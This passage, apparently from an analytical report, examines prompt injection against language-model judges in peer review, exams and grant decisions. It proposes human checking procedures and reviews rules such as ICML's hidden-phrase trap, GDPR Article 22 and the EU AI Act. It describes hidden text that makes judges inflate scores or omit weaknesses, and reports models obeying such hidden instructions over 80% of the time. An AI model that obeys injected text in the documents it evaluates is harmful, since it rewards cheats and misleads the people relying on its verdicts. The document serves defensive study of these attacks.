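|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees reached different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

Random decisions at the 2021 acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement, so the committees did better than chance, but not by much. If checkers disagreed with the judge's 2,500 favourable verdicts at the rate in the last row, they would dispute about 1,265 of them even if none had been manipulated. Exams with a detailed mark scheme should produce far less disagreement, but a 5% rate would still mean 125 disputes, compared with only six manipulated verdicts.

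A disagreement between a person and the model judge is a reason to look for an injection, but it doesn't prove there was one. The organisation also needs a baseline, which it can get by having two people independently judge the same random set of clean submissions. It can then compare their disagreement rate with the rate between people and the model judge.

Each judge needs its own baseline, because some models give higher scores than others. In the comparison of 12 reviewing models described earlier, Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B rated clean NeurIPS 2022 papers 2.43 points higher on average than human reviewers did. GPT-5.4 rated ICLR 2025 papers 0.54 points lower than human reviewers did. A score two points above the human checker's would therefore be ordinary from Llama 3.3 70B but suspicious from GPT-5.4.

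More recent figures suggest that the human baseline is getting worse at some conferences. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) fitted a model to the public first-round ratings for ICLR 2027. In its simulation, a second set of reviewers would choose only 47% of the papers the first set had accepted.

They also warn against treating agreement after discussion as accuracy. When they simulated the score changes seen at ICLR 2025 without adding new information about the papers, reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The organisation can still hold discussions, since real ones can add information, but it should keep each person's first mark.

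### Signing off a verdict or judging afresh

Many rules require only that a person take part in the decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven demanded "meaningful" human input. Green concludes from earlier research that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. For example, police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were.

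Green also argues that such rules can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and letting the agency and its supplier shift the blame to the staff who approve the output. Green wants agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that an official can't verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. An examiner, however, has the whole essay and can mark it without the language model judge. The criticism is therefore weaker when the examiner marks the essay afresh than when the examiner only approves the judge's mark.

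Suppose a paper deserves a 4, but an injection has led the judge to give it an 8 and a well-written review. A human reviewer asked to sign off the review may check each statement against the paper and find them all true. The damage may lie in what the review leaves out, as when an injection drastically shortened the section on weaknesses in DeepSeek's reviews. A reviewer who reads the paper and lists its weaknesses before seeing the review has a much better chance of noticing that the judge has missed them.

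Signing off on a model's review can also raise scores without an injection. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that reviews written entirely by a model gave substantially higher ratings than human reviews of the same papers. A reviewer who makes few changes to the model's review will keep most of the difference in ratings.

Judging first works only if people have enough time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write a reasoned decision. Those who started without a model wrote better essays than those who had one from the start when given 30 minutes, but worse essays when given 10. An employer who tells checkers to judge first but rushes them may therefore get worse decisions on honest applications. The experiment did not involve manipulation, so a model may not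 help rushed checkers in the same way when an application contains an injection.

### A checking procedure

The evidence supports separating the assessment of quality from the search for an injection, and showing the judge's verdict last. In an exam or a review process, the check could work as follows:

1. Give the checker the displayed page and the rubric, but not the judge's verdict, its reasons or any detector's warning. The checker marks the submission, and the software locks that mark. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding before seeing a recommendation reduces over-reliance, while explanations can increase it.

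2. Show the displayed page and the extracted text side by side, with the differences highlighted. The checker should also look for requests that appear in both versions, which the comparison will not highlight.

3. Reveal the judge's verdict and reasons. The checker may then change the first mark, for example because the judge found a real error, but the record should keep both marks and the reason for the change.

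4. Ask for a short reason that points to a passage in the submission, whether the checker agrees with the judge or not. Overruling the judge then takes no more work than agreeing.

5. Let the checker overrule the judge without a manager's permission. If the two marks are far apart, a second person who has seen neither should mark the submission. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, similarly propose an independent check before an important judgement can affect a decision, and a lasting record of influential reviews that later prove poorly supported. Theirs is a position paper, not a test of whether this works.

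6. Set the workload by timing experienced examiners as they mark without the judge. If they need ten minutes per script, a checker can do about 36 in six hours. A daily target of 100 would leave less than four minutes for each.

### What fresh judgement costs

The strongest argument against this procedure is the amount of human work it requires. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot in which the system produced all its reviews for the AAAI-26 conference in less than 24 hours. If people then judge every paper afresh, the organisers have paid for the model and saved little human work.

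The saving depends on how many verdicts people re-check. If one person normally marks each submission and a fresh check takes the same time, re-checking 2,500 of 10,000 verdicts saves 75% of the human work. If 80% of candidates pass an exam, re-checking every pass saves only 20%.

A conference that normally asks for several reviews per paper can save more reviewing time. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of ICLR 2027 took 188 working years, assuming three hours per review and 2,000 hours per working year. The other rows in the table apply the same assumptions to fewer reviews.

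| Human reviewing | Reviews | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| First round as it happened | 125,048 | 188 |
| One fresh review of every paper | 40,458 | 61 |
| One fresh review of the judge's top 32% | 12,947 | 19 |
| One fresh review of 1,000 random papers | 1,000 | 1.5 |

The options that take less human work provide less protection. A single human review is a noisy measure of a paper's quality, the third option leaves every rejection to the model, and the last only audits a sample.

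Signing off on a verdict is quicker than judging it afresh, but it can still take more time per manipulated verdict caught. Suppose, using invented catch rates, that signing off takes three minutes and catches 10% of manipulated verdicts, while judging afresh takes ten minutes and catches 60%. If six of 2,500 favourable verdicts were manipulated, signing off on them all would take 125 hours and catch an average of 0.6, or about 208 hours per catch. Judging them all afresh would take 417 hours and catch an average of 3.6, or about 116 hours per catch.

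### Signs that the check has become a formality

The simplest warning sign is a checker who almost never overrules the judge. Suppose two examiners working separately disagree on 10% of pass-or-fail decisions. If the checker and the judge disagree just as often, the chance that they agree on 50 scripts in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A long run of agreement could also mean that the judge is unusually good or the scripts are unusually easy, so someone else should re-mark some of the scripts.

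A high rate of overruling does not prove that a check works, either. Green cites evidence that US judges often detained people despite risk scores that recommended release. An organisation should have a third person re-mark some of the overruled verdicts as well, without knowing who gave which mark.

Because the procedure locks the first mark, the organisation can also measure how far checkers move towards the judge:

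movement = (final mark − first mark) / (judge's mark − first mark)

If a checker first gives a 4, sees the judge's 8 and settles on a 7, the movement is 0.75 of the gap between the two marks. An average close to 1 over many disagreements means that checkers are giving up their own marks for the judge's, and their recorded reasons should show whether they had good grounds. They probably had none if the reasons repeat the judge's phrases or the same sentence appears on dozens of forms.

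The time a person spends on a check is useful evidence of whether the check is real, but it is easy to misread. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but part of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect. Keystrokes are a poor measure of attention. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they resolved a defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading during the extra time.

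Checkers may also hand the work to a chatbot, which exposes a second model to the same injection. In the ICML survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers for any model to include two rare phrases in its review, but this method flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. The two percentages measure slightly different things, and the phrases could detect only some kinds of use, but the gap suggests that most violations went unnoticed.

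If these signs point to a checker who has been approving verdicts without judging them, the organisation should count those verdicts as unchecked and have someone else check them. It also has to remove them from the audit sample before calculating an error rate. If 200 of 300 apparently clean checks were only approvals, the remaining 100 support an upper limit on the error rate of about 3%, not 1%.

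## Deciding what the model may not decide alone

If people judge every submission afresh, using a model may save hardly any work. An organisation that can't do that much work has to decide which verdicts the model may give on its own. That depends on how much harm an attack could do and on what the organisation owes the people it judges.

### Reasons for limiting the model

Nobody can set a reliable upper limit on how often an adaptive attacker will succeed. The estimate for 10,000 submissions ranged from 0.3 to 180 false acceptances in a normal year, and a test sets a limit only for attackers no better than the tester. This uncertainty is a good reason to stop a model from deciding alone where the worst case would be intolerable, but not everywhere. A school that uses a model to mark practice essays can accept a worst case in which every weak essay passes. An organisation can also limit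 the harm without knowing the attackers' success rate. For example, if people judge each of a funder's 50 provisional winners afresh, an injection alone can't win a grant.

A flaw in one model can affect every verdict it gives. In the earlier example, a shared method raised the number of false acceptances from six to 168. Human examiners share prejudices too, but authors can't practise on a copy of an examiner. However, once someone finds the flaw in a model, the organisation can search every submission for attempts to exploit it and re-mark them all overnight with a repaired judge, whereas 500 examiners would need weeks. This helps only if someone finds the flaw in time, so the organisation should leave a gap between the verdicts and the final results.

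By itself, irreversible harm is a weaker reason for a human check, because people also make irreversible mistakes. Irreversibility matters more here because manipulation can go unnoticed. A wrongly accepted applicant has no reason to complain, and the applicant who lost the place usually can't know why.

Even if models resisted every injection, people would still have a right to an accountable decision-maker. Sir Ian Bauckham, head of England's exams and qualifications regulator Ofqual, argued to MPs in January 2026 that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Students can now challenge a result and ask for a second human review. Bauckham expected such appeals to be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. Students also tend to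 vehemently oppose academics using AI in marking, according to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026).

An exam board can answer for its marks without having a person mark every answer. Few people object when a machine marks a multiple-choice paper, because whoever wrote the answer key can explain and defend every mark. But when a language model gives an essay 6 and not 7, nobody at the board wrote the rule it used, and the reasons the model gives may not be what produced the score. A person who signs the result without judging the essay can't explain the score either.

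### The case for letting the model decide more

Human reviewers are scarce. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. It had to recruit over 28,000 reviewers and senior committee members, nearly three times the previous number. Reviewers are also inconsistent. In the NeurIPS experiments, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some authors also try to influence reviewers improperly. AAAI punishes offences such as inventing reviewer identities, arranging an exchange of inflated scores and coercing committee members.

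Models can already do some reviewing work well. For AAAI-26, a multi-stage system built on an OpenAI model wrote a clearly labelled review of each of 22,977 papers, for less than a dollar per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews emphasised minor issues more and contained more technical errors of their own than the human ones. Participation was voluntary, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the survey is a rough guide. In a separate test, the system found 64% of 783 planted errors, while a single prompt found 43%. The test did not include human reviewers.

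The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* makes a similar case for exams. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, points out that human markers tire and drift from the standard. In one project it describes, AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. The system sent responses it had marked with lower confidence to a person.

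These results are good reasons to use models, but they don't show how the models would perform if authors attacked them. Sending low-confidence answers to a person gives little protection, because an injection can raise the model's confidence, as it did with DeepSeek-V3. Random disagreement between human committees leaves some of the places to luck, but authors can't exploit it as they can exploit a model's weakness to injection. A model that makes fewer errors than a human panel could therefore still be the worse choice for a competition if many of its errors favour cheats.

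The case for limits weakens as models become more resistant to injection. But Kurakin and colleagues found that a model's resistance depends on how capable the attacker's model is, so an organisation that relaxes its limits because of a good test result has to repeat the test when attackers get better models.

### Separating the criticism from the score

In a position paper published in October 2026, Wang and colleagues argue for limits on both models and human reviewers, for reasons that don't depend on attacks. They took ten criteria from 13 sets of reviewer guidelines and considered whether reliable evidence for each is available when the decision is due. They found relatively reliable evidence for only one, complete reporting. Evidence is limited for five, including technical soundness and reproducibility, and unavailable for four, including novelty and significance.

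Wang and colleagues argue that without an answer key, nobody can show that a better-trained reviewer or a better model gives the right verdicts. Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem, because a single review can still steer the discussion before anyone has examined it. They therefore want to limit a judgement's influence on the decision, which they call its evaluative authority, until someone has checked the judgement. Besides the independent check and lasting record mentioned earlier, they propose that whoever writes the criticism should not also turn it into a score, and that every judgement should stay open to challenge and reversal.

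In their example, each paper goes through two separate tracks. In Track A, a model writes a critique without a score, and people record where they agree or disagree with it and what is missing before they judge the paper themselves. In Track B, people write the critiques, and a model gives each critique the rating that fits it best and checks whether the evidence supports it. An editor or conference chair sees the results of both tracks and decides.

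Track B could offer some protection from prompt injection. A model that only matches a rating to a human critique doesn't need the author's text, apart from any passages the reviewer quotes. Checking the evidence requires the paper, so the organisation would have to do that in a separate call to the model. It would also have to treat the reviewer as a possible attacker, since reviewers at these conferences are often competitors. Track A is more exposed, because an injection can make the model leave serious weaknesses out of its critique.

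Wang and colleagues tried the design on one borderline submission, with four human supervisors, an experienced chair and ChatGPT-5.1. All four supervisors found it easier to supervise the AI critique than to review a paper in the usual way, but only two chose to consult the paper. The other two would have had little chance of noticing a weakness that the critique omitted. The researchers present the trial as evidence that the procedure is workable and leave its effect on decisions to larger studies.

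If there are too few people to check every judgement, Wang and colleagues suggest starting with the most influential ones, such as clear recommendations to accept or reject. That approach could miss injections like those in Xin and colleagues' test, which raised ratings only just above the acceptance line, so the papers would have looked borderline.

### A ladder of permitted roles

An organisation can give a model more responsibility in stages and require evidence before each stage. The table lists the stages from least responsibility to most.

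| Role | What an author could gain from an injection | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Checking format | A pass for a badly formatted file | Few false alarms on honest files |
| Advising the author | Practice against the judge, if the two are alike | Little transfer of practised attacks from the adviser to the judge |
| Advising the reviewer | Advice that leaves out weaknesses | Reviewers' marks hardly move when an injection has altered the advice |
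| Ranking for attention | A place on the shortlist | Adaptive test of the whole chain; random checks of low-ranked submissions |
| Rejecting | A human reading instead of a rejection | Low rate of false rejections among honest authors; working appeals |
| Accepting | The grade, job or grant itself | Adaptive test at the real pass mark; clean audits; a tolerable worst case |

Ordinary software can count pages or detect a missing section, and instructions or arguments in the submission cannot affect how it does so. If a language model does these checks instead, authors should be able to correct their files and resubmit.

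Conferences differ on whether authors may get feedback from a model before they submit. ICML planned to let authors submit drafts to an advanced reasoning model until a few days before the 2026 deadline, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. AAAI did not let authors try its reviewing system before submission, according to its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). AAAI's rule is safer when the same system will later review the papers. ICML's plan carries less risk than it otherwise would because the conference did not use the model as a judge, but authors could still practise injections on it, aimed at reviewers who paste papers into a similar chatbot.

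Advice to reviewers can affect a decision even if it contains no score. In the AAAI-26 survey, 13.8% of the committee members who answered reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed. An organisation can test this influence. Reviewers first mark a set of weak papers on their own. Half then read advice that a model wrote from clean copies of the papers, and half read advice that it wrote from copies containing an injection. If the second group raises its marks more, the injection is influencing people through the model.

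Even when people plan to read every submission, a model's ranking can lead to rejections, because if they run out of time, nobody reads the submissions at the bottom. Suppose a funder's staff can read 500 of 10,000 applications, and a shared injection method puts 168 weak ones among the 500. Even if the staff reject all 168, another 168 applicants have lost their chance of a human reading. Reading a random sample from below the cut-off would give a few of these applicants another chance and let the staff estimate how many good applications the ranking misses.

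A model needs the most evidence if it is to accept submissions without a human check. By the rule of three, to show that an attack flips the verdict on fewer than 1% of weak submissions, a tester needs to try about 300 of them and find no flips after hundreds of adaptive attempts on each. The tests of judges described earlier fall well short of this, so a model should not accept alone where places are scarce or the result is hard to reverse. A model that marks mock exams needs much less evidence, because a false pass does little harm and a teacher can correct it.

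Whenever an event calls for a full re-check, the organisation should also return the decision to people until it has repeated the tests.

### Why accepting and rejecting need different rules

An author normally uses an injection to get a favourable verdict. If people judge afresh every submission the model would accept, and the model alone rejects the others, an injection gains the author only a human reading. This arrangement deals with false acceptances fairly well, but honest authors whom the model rejects get no human review. They have the strongest claim to an explanation, and some may have lost marks for cautious wording or because a detector raised a false alarm.

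People therefore have to check acceptances to protect against injection, and rejections to be fair to individuals. How much work each involves depends on how many authors succeed. The table assumes 10,000 submissions and ten minutes per check.

| Setting | Checking every acceptance | Checking every rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Exam that 80% pass | 1,333 hours | 333 hours |
| Competition for 50 grants | 8 hours | 1,658 hours |

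A funder can easily have people check every winning application, then offer rejected applicants an appeal and re-check a random sample of the rejections. An exam board can have people re-mark every failing script and a sample of the passes. But if the exam licenses doctors, a false pass could harm patients, so people should check all the passes too, despite the cost.

An author may want the model to raise no flag, rather than to accept something, as in the earlier example of police reports. A company answering a complaint may want the case closed. In such systems, people should check a share of the files that the model would leave unflagged or close.

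### What current rules allow

ICML's organisers surveyed past reviewers before writing their rules for 2026, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025). About 40% of respondents strongly preferred to review under a complete ban on language models, and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive policy. As authors, they split about evenly. Only 74 of the 500 people surveyed replied, so the percentages are rough.

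The conference therefore adopted two policies, and matched papers with reviewers according to what both sides would accept. ICML's Policy A banned language models throughout reviewing, except for incidental use in tools like search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers give a paper to a model that met certain privacy conditions. They could ask it to explain concepts, find related work and polish a finished review, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. The organisers admitted that they could not enforce some parts, such as the privacy conditions. Injections also remain a risk under Policy B, because the model receives the whole paper, including any hidden text, and a biased answer to a permitted question could still influence the reviewer.

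AAAI uses a model to review papers, but the AI reviews contain no ratings or recommendations, and people make all the decisions. For the February 2027 conference, reviewers see the AI review only after submitting their own, which should reduce anchoring. But a model also summarises the reviewers' discussion for the senior committee member who recommends a decision. And authors whose papers are rejected in the first phase cannot respond, even if a mistaken AI review contributed to the rejection.

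The AAAI-26 FAQ describes safeguards that detect and flag attacks in manuscripts. It mentions tests against known attacks but not adaptive ones. The system used the original PDF alongside an OCR version, so OCR alone did not keep hidden text from the model.

Other conferences rely more on disclosure. ICLR required its 2026 participants to disclose any use of a language model. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, also requires reviewers to evaluate each submission personally and verify any AI analysis they rely on. With disclosure, organisers who find an injection in a paper at least know which reviews to check first.

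Some funders have been stricter. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques, mainly to keep the applications confidential. A funder could remove that objection by running a model on its own computers, but it would still face prompt injection.

In exams, Ofqual (2024) does not allow AI to be the sole marker of students' work. Its regulations require human judgement in marking, and it was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. It does allow AI to support human markers and check the quality of their marking. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* traces the rule to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person". Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 and confirmed that its regulatory approach "remains the same", in a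 notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The word "sole" leaves some doubt about whether an examiner could comply just by signing off a model's marks.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the law's preamble is online recruitment without human intervention. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Nominal human involvement may not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself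 an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it.

This law may change. The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). Member states were still negotiating the wider package of GDPR changes in May 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026), so an employer should check which version is in force before relying on an exception.

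The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, filter job applications or help courts interpret facts and law, but it does not list peer review of research papers. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. It doesn't generally require a person to confirm each verdict. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, which could cover the lowest roles on the ladder. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as exams and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

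Article 22 mainly protects the person the system judges. An honest applicant can contest their own rejection, but usually not the mistaken acceptance of the applicant who took their place. An employer could review every disputed rejection and still let all the manipulated applications through. Legal compliance is therefore poor evidence that an evaluation is safe from injection.

### How ICML enforced its ban

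ICML itself used prompt injection to catch reviewers who broke Policy A. The organisers hid text in every submitted PDF instructing any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, which gives about 14 billion possible pairs. If a review under Policy A contained its paper's two phrases, a person checked it before the organisers took any action, partly to avoid punishing reviewers who had noticed the hidden text and were reporting it.

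Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in a post, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers flagged and deleted 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. They also deleted all other reviews by the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged, and removed those reviewers from the reviewer pool.

The organisers also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Each paper had to name one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 flagged reviewers had been named on papers still under consideration. The other 108 had not, so no papers were rejected because of them. The first version of the post linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, but the organisers later corrected it.

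They put the chance of even one false flag among all the Policy A reviews at one in 10,000. This figure is believable because it depends on the organisers' own random draw. ICML did not use detectors of AI-written text, which have to guess from a person's style. An honest reviewer would have been falsely flagged only if they happened to use both phrases drawn for that paper. The calculation covers only such accidents, so a human still had to check whether a reviewer had quoted the phrases or files had been mixed up.

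The penalties are harder to defend than the detection. Co-authors had their paper rejected because of one person's review of somebody else's work, however good their own paper was. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and other papers needed new reviewers.

The method also caught mainly careless reviewers, because it had been public for almost the whole review period and, as the organisers acknowledged, was easy to get round. If models obeyed the instruction 80% of the time, the 795 flags would correspond to only about 1,000 reviews copied from a model with little change. Reviewers' admissions in the survey described earlier suggest a far higher number.

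Researchers objected publicly when NeurIPS used a similar method later in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship that reviewing depends on, according to The Transmitter. Auer had rejected one paper because its authors seemed to have hidden the prompt, but he reversed his decision after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called the method a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the bigger problems with peer review. But Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of pasted reviews.

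NeurIPS may also have weaker evidence against the reviewers it caught. One of its phrases was "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers they reviewed. Without random phrases for each paper or some other evidence, the organisers couldn't give an error rate like ICML's.

ICML's method worked because the reviewers' tools were vulnerable to prompt injection. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. In each of the 795 reviews, a model followed text that the reviewer couldn't see on the page, and the reviewer submitted the result.

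The organisers' instruction was to add two odd phrases to the review, which doesn't conflict with the task of judging the paper. An author's hidden request for praise does conflict with that task, so it might have succeeded less often. But hidden text from an author could have reached the reviewers' models by the same route. A conference that bans language models should therefore still remove authors' hidden text before sending papers out, because some reviewers will use a model anyway.
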